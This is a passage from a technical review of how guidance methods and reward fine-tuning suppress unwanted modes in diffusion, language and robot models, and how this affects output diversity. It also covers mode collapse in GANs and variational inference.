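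The method uses the score, the gradient of the log density at the current noise level. Let $s$ be the reference model's score and $s_B$ the score of a model that produces only B. By Bayes' rule, $s_B-s=\nabla\log p_t(B\mid x)$, so this difference points towards B. Negative prompting subtracts a fixed multiple of it:

$$s_{\mathrm{guided}}=s-\lambda\,(s_B-s).$$

The direction is right, but the strength is wrong. Deep inside B, $p_t(B\mid x)$ is close to 1 and nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero and the sampler hardly pushes at all. Far from B, the probability is tiny but its logarithm still changes quickly, so the push is strong. For two Gaussian clusters of equal width, centred at $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, substituting their scores shows that a sample near A moves as though A's centre were at

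$$\mu_A+\lambda(\mu_A-\mu_B).$$

If the centres are 10 units apart and $\lambda=1$, guidance shifts A's apparent centre by another 10 units, even though samples of A would not have ended up in B. Koulischer and colleagues caution that these low-dimensional failures may be less severe in real images, where negative prompting is often useful.

### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Koulischer and colleagues derive the correct strength by asking for the distribution of everything except B, which is proportional to $p_t(x)\,(1-p_t(B\mid x))$. This is the exact correction for an unlimited penalty, where $h_t=1-p_t(B\mid x)$. The chain rule gives

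$$\nabla\log\big(1-p_t(B\mid x)\big)=-\frac{p_t(B\mid x)}{1-p_t(B\mid x)}\,(s_B-s).$$

Dynamic Negative Guidance therefore pushes in the same direction as negative prompting, but with a weight equal to the odds that B is forming. If the probability that B is forming is 0.1, the weight is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the weight is 1, and at 0.99 it is 99. The method barely changes a sample on its way to A, C or D.

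To estimate the probability, the method starts from a guess and updates it after each step. The reference model predicts the next position as $m$, while the B-only model predicts $m_B$. If the sample actually moves to $x'$ and the step's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the update is

$$\log p_{\mathrm{new}}=\log p_{\mathrm{old}}+\frac{\|x'-m\|^2-\|x'-m_B\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The estimate rises if the sample lands closer to the B-only prediction. In practice, Koulischer and colleagues shrink each update, often to about a fifth, to reduce random fluctuations. They also add a small upward bias and keep the probability between fixed limits.

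They tested the method on a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture, guiding samples away from one mode. With the exact probability, Dynamic Negative Guidance matched positive guidance towards the other modes and reproduced the target distribution, while negative prompting failed completely. To check the estimated probability, they drew 100,000 samples without guidance and separated those that ended in the unwanted mode from the rest. The average estimate followed the exact value in both groups. However, the unwanted mode they chose was far from the others, which made the probability easier to estimate.

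A second test measured suppression and coverage together on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The target distribution had no images from the removed class and equal shares of the other nine. When few images from the removed class still appeared, Dynamic Negative Guidance came closer to this target than negative prompting for all four classes tested. The guidance method required a second diffusion model trained only on the class to be removed.

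With Stable Diffusion, the same network can make both predictions from different prompts. For the prompt "English breakfast", both methods could remove the egg. When the negative prompt was an unrelated skyline, negative prompting still changed the picture, including a tea cup, while the dynamic weight fell towards zero. The experiment covered only five prompts, and no classifier was used to check whether the unwanted objects were gone.

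### When the estimated probability is unreliable

The odds $p/(1-p)$ rise steeply near $p=1$, so raising the estimate from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight about tenfold. A finite penalty would cap the exact weight at $e^{\Delta/\beta}-1$, or about 6.4 in the four-mode example at $\beta=0.5$, but with an unlimited penalty the weight has no upper bound.

*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh et al., 2026) argues that text prompts also create the opposite problem. "Not an airplane" is a clear alternative when there are ten fixed classes, but "not violent" covers a vast and poorly defined set of images. In the paper's tests, the estimated probability often stayed too low for the weight to have much effect. Exaggerating each update strengthened the suppression but damaged ordinary images, and capping the weight to prevent this generally let more unwanted images through.

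Concept Removal Guidance replaces the probability with a score for how strongly the unwanted concept is present. The score increases when the network's noise prediction for the user's prompt is closer to its prediction for the unwanted concept than to its prediction without a prompt. It combines evidence from earlier steps with a forecast of the finished image. If the score $S$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the sampler leaves the step unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts the unwanted direction $d$ with weight

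$$\omega=\frac{S-\tau}{k\|d\|^2},$$

where $k$ sets the influence of the forecast. This is the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold, although Choi and colleagues usually multiply it by a further factor to strengthen suppression. There is no division by $1-p$, so the weight does not explode as the evidence for the concept becomes overwhelming.

They tested nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The table gives the share of images that a detector classed as unsafe for three sets of such prompts. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from the unguided model's images on ordinary prompts, where lower is better.

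| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | Change to ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.854 | 0.655 | 0.949 | – |
| Negative prompting | 0.338 | 0.183 | 0.453 | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, updates × 1.5 | 0.225 | 0.183 | 0.139 | 56.0 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, updates × 2 | 0.126 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 57.3 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.164 | 36.1 |

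The paper's main comparison uses the 1.5 setting for Dynamic Negative Guidance. Doubling the updates makes Dynamic Negative Guidance more competitive and gives it the lowest leakage on MMA-Diff. Concept Removal Guidance has a clearer advantage on ordinary images, which it changes much less.

The experiment that removed Van Gogh's style also tested whether other artists' styles survived. According to GPT-4o, the share of Van Gogh prompts that produced his style fell from 80% to 10%, but the share of prompts for four other artists that produced the correct style also fell, from 90% to 78%. According to thirty human judges, the Van Gogh share fell from 84% to 26% and the share for the other artists did not fall (80% before, 82% after). Each prompt named the artist, so these figures measure whether the model can still produce a style when asked, not whether a general prompt would produce the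 remaining styles in their original proportions. Making the smallest change at each step does not guarantee that it would.

### Plug-in guidance

For a general reward, samplers often replace the average in $h_t$ with an average over $k$ possible finished outputs, a method called plug-in guidance, and differentiate this estimate with respect to the current sample. To save computation, $k$ is often very small. With $k=1$ the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the correction is the gradient of the reward divided by $\beta$.

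Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the consequences for a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a chosen point. Exact tilting reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/(1+2\sigma^2/\beta)$, while plug-in guidance with $k=1$ reduces it to $\sigma^2e^{-2\sigma^2/\beta}$. In one of their examples, the variance is 0.5, the reward peaks 2.5 units from the centre and $\beta=1/3$. By their formulas, exact tilting moves the centre 1.88 units towards the peak and leaves a variance of 0.125. Plug-in guidance moves the centre 3.07 units, past the peak, and leaves a variance of only 0.025. Using more outputs helps slowly, because the distance between the results for $k$ outputs and for one grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$.

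*How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) finds the same exponential loss of variance in greedy guidance, which follows the reward gradient at the single output the flow would reach from the current sample. Stopping the guidance early, for example at $t=0.3$, kept the variance close to the target's while still moving samples towards higher reward.

Plug-in guidance can also fail to shift probability between modes. In the two-mode test, the reward is a step, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary. Plug-in guidance therefore does nothing, and the unwanted mode keeps its probability of one half for any finite $k$. In the experiment it kept 0.498, compared with 0.0067 in the exact target. The exact correction works because it differentiates the probability of reaching B, as Dynamic Negative Guidance does. When the reward was smooth, plug-in guidance did favour the wanted mode, so the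 total failure is specific to rewards without a useful gradient. Even with a smooth reward, a high-reward mode far from the current sample has little influence, because the predicted outputs rarely land there.

### Best-of-n sampling and reward damping

Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the two-mode test, an unwanted output is kept only if all $n$ are unwanted, so leakage is $2^{-n}$. Measured leakage was 0.260 for two outputs, 0.069 for four and 0.004 for eight. Since guidance had no effect here, redrawing until an output was acceptable would have removed all leakage in two draws on average.

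Best-of-n can also reduce coverage. In the four-mode example, if A, C and D have equal rewards and the sampler breaks ties at random, they keep their 4 : 2 : 1 proportions. But if D scores even slightly higher, the sampler picks D whenever it appears, so with eight outputs D's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.57. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the method depends critically on the quality of the reward model used for selection.

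Reward damping addresses the excessive concentration within a mode. It weakens the early guidance by replacing $\beta$ with a larger value:

$$\beta_t=\beta+2s_t,\qquad \frac{1}{s_t}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{t^2}{(1-t)^2}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the variance of the finished output given the current sample. In the Gaussian example, the guidance strength $1/\beta_t$ rises from 0.75 to 3 as the output settles. For a single, round Gaussian with this reward, damping recovers the exact target without extra computation. For other distributions, $\sigma$ is a setting to tune. Damping cannot help with a step reward, because the guidance it scales down is already zero.

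Dandapanthula and Boffi combined the two remedies on their checkerboard, where $\beta=0.1$ and the reward has a single smooth peak.

| Method | Mean reward | Covariance trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilted distribution | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Plug-in, $k=1$ | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Plug-in, $k=8$ | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

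Plug-in guidance left too many samples in distant squares, even with eight predicted outputs per step. Selecting the best of two came close to the target, but selecting the best of four concentrated the samples too tightly. Damping brought the best-of-four result back near the target. However, matching the mean and the total variance does not guarantee the right share of samples in each square. A developer without the exact target also would not know which combination of $n$ and damping to choose.

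On the image generator FLUX.1, plug-in guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise. The reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether a picture clearly showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". Its average probability of a yes was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with plug-in guidance and 0.83 with damping. Selecting the best of 16 images gave 0.90 without guidance and 0.91 with damping, so selection accounted for nearly all the improvement. Each condition had only 20 images.

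### Why a failed suppression may not be the target's fault

Fine-tuning can reproduce these errors. Lee and colleagues show that many fine-tuning methods for diffusion and flow models train the network to match a guided score, and differ mainly in how they estimate the guidance and how strongly they apply it at each noise level. A network that perfectly learns a biased estimate will therefore be biased too. Approximate classifier guidance also gave a biased result on the grid of 25 Gaussians, where the target itself contained all nine wanted modes. Dandapanthula and Boffi leave preference fine-tuning to future work, so it is still unclear how much of the bias they describe carries over to trained networks.

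The failures to expect depend on the estimator. Adjoint Matching, like plug-in guidance, needs a reward with a useful gradient, whereas REINFORCE uses only the reward's value, so it can learn from a yes-or-no classifier.

If a penalty treats all wanted outputs alike, a developer can check the target, even for a large model, by drawing samples from the reference model, discarding every B and counting the samples in each remaining mode. If the reward also distinguishes between wanted outputs, the developer can instead filter the samples with the acceptance rule that produced the exact checkerboard target. If C and D are common among the samples kept but rare in the tuned model, training or sampling made them rare. If they are already rare among the samples kept, the reward or $\beta$ needs to change.

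## Evidence from image, language and control models, and whether suppressed modes are gone

Researchers can use the cluster centres of a synthetic distribution to tell which mode each sample belongs to, but they have no list of the modes for a prompt such as "a woman with sunglasses". Those who study large models therefore usually measure how varied the outputs are and treat a fall in variety as a sign of lost modes.

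### Measuring variety without labelled modes

The most common way to measure diversity in image models is to generate images from the same prompt with different random seeds, which set the starting noise. A separate network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is the average distance between pairs of images. DreamSim, LPIPS and DINO are three ways of computing that distance.

This score falls whether training removes a wanted mode or an unwanted one. Suppose that two images from the same mode are at distance 0 and two from different modes are at distance 1. The average distance is then $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of mode $k$. In the four-mode example it is 0.70 for the reference model and 0.57 for the filtered distribution, so suppressing B perfectly lowers the score by 18%. Deleting the wanted mode C and keeping B would give 0.59. Recall, the share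 of the reference model's images that the tuned model can still roughly reproduce, has the same weakness, since removing only B lowers it to about 0.70. To detect damage to the wanted modes, one has to discard the unwanted images from both models' samples before comparing them.

For text, researchers usually count distinct answers instead. Ordinary reward training barely changed that count in the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. Accuracy over many attempts is the main evidence for training only on wrong answers, but it cannot replace such a count.

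Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, ask for variety explicitly and check whether it appears. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- Identity prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and features. The score is the average similarity between the generated faces, so lower is better.
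- Style prompts name 27 art styles. The score estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the model's images would match, relative to the same estimate for real paintings.
- Layout prompts ask for two to five objects. The score measures how much the objects' positions differ between images made from one prompt.
- Tonal prompts ask for bright, dark, muted or vivid pictures. The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

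Apart from the layout score, these measures compare images from different prompts. A poor identity score means that the model draws similar faces for people whom the prompts describe differently. The distributions for separate prompts have moved towards each other, which is a different failure from losing modes within one prompt.

### Preference mode collapse

Chen and colleagues use the term "preference mode collapse" for when a model trained on human preferences converges on a narrow set of high-scoring images. They fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1 with HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are versions of GRPO for image generators. SRPO is another existing method, and Chen and colleagues developed D²-Align.

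| Training | HPS-v2.1 reward | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
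| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's reward | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost about three quarters of the style coverage. It also followed instructions less well, with its score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, falling from 0.663 to 0.517. When 20 evaluators picked the model that best delivered the requested variety of tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the untuned model 26.7%.

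Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model. In one example, a prompt asked for minimalism and the tuned generator produced an oily, over-rendered picture. A person gave it a low score, but the reward model gave it a high one. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the reward model's prompt, its score for glossy pictures dropped. Instead of hand-picked words, D²-Align adds a learned vector to the reward model's representation of every prompt, then trains the generator on the corrected reward.

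The main comparison does not isolate the effect of this correction, because D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods trained it for 300. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and largely avoided the collapse without the correction. The last row of the table is a fairer test, because DanceGRPO kept its own settings and only the reward changed. The collapse disappeared, but the HPS-v2.1 score rose by only 0.009, compared with 0.051 under the original reward, so the collapse may have disappeared only because the model changed less. Comparing the two rewards at equal KL divergence from the reference model would test this.

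D²-Align adds to the doubt because it chooses the vector that gives the frozen, untuned generator's images the highest scores. The corrected reward may therefore partly favour images that resemble the reference model's, in which case it regularises the tuning as well as correcting the reward's preferences.

### The reward's bias and the strength of regularisation

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) had earlier concluded the opposite, that flaws in existing reward models are not the cause. They proved that maximising expected reward without regularisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring image, whatever the reward function. The proof applies only when there is a single best image, which a pure penalty on B does not provide.

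*Beyond the Dirac Delta* gives another reason, which comes from on-policy training. The KL penalty is computed on samples from the current model, so once a kind of image stops appearing, the penalty produces almost no update that would bring it back, even if the optimum still contains it.

The log-ratio formula combines the two diagnoses. The reward model's bias sets the difference in reward between two wanted images, and $\beta$ divides that difference, so the loss depends on both. An experiment can only measure how much the loss changes when one of them changes. The DanceGRPO rerun changed the reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports the effect of adding a KL penalty when training two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with PickScore, another model of human preferences. DRIFT is the paper's own method, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images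 in a set.

| Generator | Training | Reward (0 to 1) | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 | None | 0.265 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 79.0 |
| | GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.199 | 36.9 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 43.7 |
| | DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.297 | 44.9 |
| Version 3.5 Medium | None | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| | GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
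| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.083 | 39.1 |
| | DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

On both generators, the KL penalty prevented less than a tenth of the loss in DreamSim distance under GRPO. A stronger penalty would prevent more of the loss but probably lower the reward further, so these figures do not show the most regularisation can do. Finding the right strength takes a lot of compute. Jena and colleagues report that the larger model SDXL gave good images at a penalty weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

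DRIFT changes three parts of training. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group of them that are close together, which tends to leave out images with extreme rewards. It adds noise to the representation of the prompt. It also adds a bonus to each image's reward for its distance from the others in its group.

This produced the highest reward and the most distance between images of any reward-trained model in the table. But the bonus uses DreamSim, so the DreamSim scores are high partly because training optimised them. On version 1.5, DRIFT's images differ more from one another than those of GRPO with a KL penalty, but its recall is almost the same, so they don't cover noticeably more of what the reference model could produce. On version 3.5 Medium, recall doubled, but only to 0.172.

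The paper also presents a theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but its own formula contradicts this. The bonuses along a sampling path add up to a constant times the diversity of the finished image, so two images with equal original rewards can have different total rewards. The bonus therefore changes the target, which plausibly explains its success.

In all these experiments the reward ranks acceptable images against one another, rather than penalising a single mode and treating the rest alike. The experiments show that large image models lose variety under this kind of reward, for which even the ideal distribution is lopsided, but they do not measure how much variety would be lost under a pure penalty.

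### Robot policies

Control tasks have better labels, because a simulator records which goal a robot reached or which way it went around an obstacle. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* uses these records to count modes before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained policies are diffusion models that turn random noise into movements.

In the paper's four-goal navigation task, the rewards were changed by rotating all four reward peaks by 22.5 or 45 degrees. The peaks are equally high, so the reward favours no goal over another. Even so, DPPO, which updates the policy's weights, reliably reached an average of only 2.3 of the four goals after the 22.5-degree rotation and 1.7 after the 45-degree rotation, although it succeeded in every episode.

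Because the rewards are equal, the loss must come from training rather than a preference in the reward. After a rotation, the policy probably reaches one of the new goals before the others, and on-policy updates then reinforce whatever it does most often. Sinha and colleagues' formula describes the same feedback for outcomes with equal rewards.

The paper's remedy first gives the modes labels. At the start of each episode it draws a code $z$, say a number from 0 to 3. A small steering network uses the code to choose the noise that the policy receives, and a classifier $q$ tries to guess the code from the states $s$ that the robot visits. The robot earns a bonus of

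$$\lambda\big(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. With four equally likely codes, a confident correct guess is worth $\lambda\ln 4\approx1.39\lambda$ and a guess at chance level is worth nothing. If every code led to the same goal, the classifier could do no better than chance and the bonus would vanish. Training uses only the bonus at first, so that the codes separate the existing modes before the task reward comes in.

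The table gives the average number of modes that each method solved at least 80% of the time. The residual method adds a small correction to the pretrained policy's actions, and the steering method changes only the policy's noise.

| Task | Modes | DPPO: without, with bonus | Residual: without, with bonus | Steering: without, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, rotated 22.5° | 4 | 2.3, 4.0 | 4.0, 4.0 | 1.0, 1.3 |
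| Navigation, rotated 45° | 4 | 1.7, 3.0 | 2.0, 4.0 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Lifting a peg | 2 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.7, 1.7 |
| Avoiding obstacles | 24 | 6.3, 9.7 | 1.0, 7.3 | 2.0, 10.0 |

In the obstacle task, the modes are 24 routes of different lengths, and the paper suggests that training may favour the shorter ones. The pretrained policy solved 20 routes. Ordinary fine-tuning left between one and six, with success rates of 98 to 100%, so a developer who tracked only success would have seen an improvement. Fine-tuning with the bonus preserved at most half of the original 20.

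The paper's entropy score, which is 1 when all modes are used equally, barely reflects this loss. It was 0.63 for the pretrained policy and 0.58 for the steering method with the bonus, although the steering method solved half as many routes. The pretrained policy used its many routes unevenly, and the tuned policy presumably spread its runs more evenly over fewer routes.

The bonus rewards behaviours that a classifier can tell apart, so it need not preserve the reference proportions. Two codes sometimes lead to the same route. After the larger rotation, the residual method kept three goals with four codes and all four goals with eight, while DPPO did worse with more codes. Too large a $\lambda$ lowers the success rate, because the robot then gets more reward for recognisable behaviour than for finishing the task.

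### Safety rewards and the variety of permitted output

The most direct evidence on mode suppression would come from fine-tuning a large model with a safety reward, then measuring how often the forbidden content still appears and how varied the permitted output is. Few studies measure both. Studies of content removal mostly check whether the content is gone and whether the model still works on other requests.

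*ForceForget* (2026) warns that training an image generator on a safety reward alone can make it drift towards arbitrary pictures, because the safety detector covers only some kinds of content. It therefore adds a second reward for images that match a fixed description, a photo of a clothed person, so that probability removed from the unwanted mode moves to a sensible replacement. But by the log-ratio formula, this reward also raises the probability of that replacement relative to every other acceptable image. The second reward keeps the output relevant but may reduce its variety.

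*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trains an image generator on its own samples, partly to catch unsafe content that emerges during training. It compares its method with earlier safety methods on several measures, including forgetting and performance on unfamiliar unsafe prompts, but not on the variety of safe images. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports both erasure and the retention of unrelated concepts, across celebrities, objects, copyrighted characters, nudity and artistic styles. Testing retention comes closer to measuring coverage, but a model that draws the same dog every time could still pass a test of whether it can draw a dog.

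The evidence from language models is similar. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes PURGE, which gives an answer a reward of 1 if it contains no forbidden words or phrases, and 0 otherwise. A model that answered every question on the topic with the same stock sentence would earn full reward, so only the KL penalty and training on other data discourage collapse.

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of training reduces the probability of forbidden words after $T$ steps to at most $(1-\eta\epsilon)^T$ times its starting value, where $\eta\epsilon$ is the smallest fraction that any step removes. The paper notes that this bound approaches zero without reaching it. With a finite reward and a KL penalty, the exact optimum still gives forbidden words some probability, so if training converges to that optimum, the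 probability cannot keep falling by a fixed percentage at every step.

The second result uses the KL divergence to limit how much the model's average usefulness on other questions can change. This limit does not protect coverage, because if A, C and D are equally useful answers, moving all their probability to A leaves the average unchanged.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) suggests why the two measurements rarely appear together. Work on safety treats uniform output as a sign of reliability, while work on creativity and culture treats it as a defect. The paper says that researchers widely attribute the sameness of chatbot answers to safety-driven training, but it is summarising their views and does not separate the effect of safety rewards from that of other preference training. It also cites a finding by Mire and colleagues that reward models penalise dialects such as African American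 English. This is an example of the false-positive problem, in which the reward penalises a wanted mode as if it were an unwanted one.

A study could fill this gap with standard tools by generating images from the reference and tuned models for the same prompts, discarding the unsafe ones, and comparing the average distance between the remaining images within each set. In the idealised four-mode calculation, that distance would be 0.57 for both models if the penalty had removed only B. If D had gone too, it would be 0.44 for the tuned model.

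### Suppression and erasure

A model that never produces B in testing may still be able to produce it. In the four-mode example at $\beta=0.1$, ideal fine-tuning lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.00002. If each mode is a single token, a network can do this by lowering B's logit by 10 relative to the others, which leaves everything else it has learned about B in place.

The training objective does not require the network to lose the ability to represent B. The reward and the KL penalty depend only on the output distribution, so two networks with the same outputs receive the same value even if only one can still represent B. On-policy updates also shrink as B becomes rare, which leaves little pressure to change the weights further.

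The best experimental evidence comes from an attempt to restore wanted modes. In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) start with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after a fast method of reward training has made its images repetitive. They think such training mostly redistributes probability among things the model learned in pretraining, so the missing modes are suppressed rather than deleted.

The reward training had left the original weights frozen and changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. For the repair, the researchers generate two images from the same prompt and starting noise. In one, the original model takes every third step. In the other, the tuned model takes every third step without the prompt, which brings out the tendencies it has acquired. The researchers compare the two images using the original reward, then train the adapter towards the better one and away from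 the worse. They also ensure that at least half of the preferred images are ones the original model helped generate.

The repair was run separately on two models, one trained with PickScore and the other with GenEval's automatic check of object counts, colours and positions.

| Model | PickScore | DreamSim distance | GenEval score | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
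| After reward training | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| After 50 steps of repair | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

Bao and colleagues report that the repair kept about 99% of the reward in both cases. For PickScore, this figure overstates how much of the gain from training survived, because the untuned model already scores 92% of the tuned value. The repair kept 86% of that gain for PickScore and 97% for GenEval. It recovered 57% of the lost distance between images for PickScore and 43% for GenEval. These last two percentages are approximate because the untuned model generated its images with stronger prompt guidance than the tuned and repaired models did.

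The images also changed in ways that a distance cannot measure. After GenEval training, prompts about counting objects produced plain white backgrounds, which make objects easier for the checker to count. The repair brought back varied backgrounds and kept the counts correct. Under PickScore, diversity recovered until about step 35, then declined slightly as the earlier patterns returned.

Jena and colleagues had found something similar without repair training. They used the original model to guide the early part of sampling, which determines the broad kind of image, and the tuned model to guide the later part. This restored much of the variety in pose and background while keeping the tuned model's visual quality.

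Both results support the claim that fine-tuning had suppressed the lost modes. They are weaker evidence that the tuned weights still contain those modes, because both methods use the original model. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the modes necessarily survive there. Training that overwrites all the weights could destroy more, and neither experiment tests how much.

If a wanted kind of image can vanish from the samples but remain available in the weights, an unwanted kind can too. Researchers have recovered removed concepts from tuned image models, and *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports this for unsafe content.

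A developer therefore needs to test for leakage and erasure separately. If B never appears in a very large set of samples, that puts an upper limit on B's probability only for the prompts and sampling method used. The model might still produce B often under other prompts, or after someone changes its weights.

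## Mode loss in other generative models

Generative models were losing modes before reward fine-tuning became common. In every case some kinds of output disappear from the samples, but the causes differ. Sometimes the best solution to the training objective lacks those modes, and sometimes it includes them but training fails to reach it. A remedy for one cause may not help with another.

### Generative adversarial networks

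A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an output, and the critic, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample is real rather than generated. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator's task to "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", in which the reward is the critic's score, which changes as the critic learns.

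Each sample's reward depends on that sample alone, so the generator is not directly penalised for omitting a mode. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best generator against a fixed critic puts all its probability on the point the critic scores highest. Optimising against a fixed critic is reward maximisation with $\beta = 0$. Only the critic's later updates push the generator back towards the modes it left out.

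Suppose that the training data follow the four-mode distribution. If $p_G$ is the generator's distribution, the best possible critic gives an output the score

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}.$$

If a generator produces only A, A scores $0.4/1.4\approx0.29$, while B, C and D all score 1. The generator can then raise its score by switching entirely to C. Once the critic has adjusted, C scores only $0.2/1.2\approx0.17$ and A scores 1 again. Training can cycle like this indefinitely, even though the ideal solution contains every mode. In that solution the generator matches the data, so all four modes score 0.5 and switching between them wouldn't raise its score.

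Metz and colleagues saw this cycling on a ring of eight Gaussians. Their standard GAN gave significant probability to only one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring. To fix this, they used unrolling, which calculates how the critic would change over its next few updates and trains the generator against that future critic. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly covered all eight clusters. On a harder test with 1,000 modes, one for each combination of three handwritten digits, ten steps raised the average number of modes covered from 628 to 817. With a smaller critic, the average rose from 31 to 327.

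The choice of divergence does not explain mode collapse in GANs. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, GANs trained to minimise an approximate forward KL divergence also produce few modes. GANs often produce fewer modes than the network can represent, whereas the reverse KL divergence favours covering as many as the model can.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode loss to the critic's task. If a single boundary separates all real examples from all generated ones, the generator can succeed by moving its samples just past that boundary at one spot. The paper's loss scores each generated sample relative to a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real example. With the same stabilising penalties, a generator trained with this loss produced all 1,000 digit combinations, compared with 693 for the classic loss.

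The classic loss also distorted the proportions of the modes it kept. Its reverse KL divergence from the equal target was 0.927 nats. An even spread over 693 modes would give $\ln(1000/693)\approx0.367$ nats, so the other 0.560 nats come from unequal shares. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) notes that a generator can reach every mode and still produce little variety within each, a problem that a count of modes would miss. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

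Reward fine-tuning with a fixed reward lacks the cycling seen in GANs and the correction that comes with it. If a GAN's generator drops C, the discriminator soon gives a high score to samples from C. A fixed penalty on B never raises the reward for C, so only the KL penalty pushes the model to restore C.

### Variational inference

Statisticians use variational inference when they can compute a target density up to a constant but cannot easily sample from it. They choose a family of simpler distributions and look for the member with the lowest reverse KL divergence from the target. KL-regularised fine-tuning also minimises reverse KL divergence, with the tilted distribution as its target, so mode dropping in variational inference might seem to explain mode collapse in fine-tuned models.

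In variational inference, modes are usually lost because the approximating family is too simple for the target distribution. The mean-field method, for example, treats all coordinates as independent. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) gives the first theoretical explanation of why the best mean-field approximation to a distribution with two well-separated clusters tends to put most of its probability near one of them. The outcome depends crucially on the clusters' relative positions.

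Mode loss can depend on where the modes lie relative to the coordinate axes. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3). An approximation that covers both with independent coordinates must also produce points near (3, −3) and (−3, 3), where the target has almost no probability. Its reverse KL divergence is about 6.6 nats, compared with $\ln2\approx0.69$ for an approximation that covers only one cluster. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees places both clusters on the same axis, and independent coordinates can then describe the target exactly. Sheng and colleagues therefore add a rotation to the method, which improved coverage in their tests.

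A large neural network is much less restricted, and a flexible enough family can fit every mode under either KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that collapse in reward tuning often comes from the target distribution, which a larger network would only match more closely. They also show that adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward is not the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from a fixed target, so the "mass covering" behaviour does not carry over.

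Their argument concerns the best solution, which training may not find. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, found collapse even when the variational family could express every mode. They identify two mechanisms. In "mean alignment", parts of the model converge on the same mode, and in "vanishing weight", a part loses its probability.

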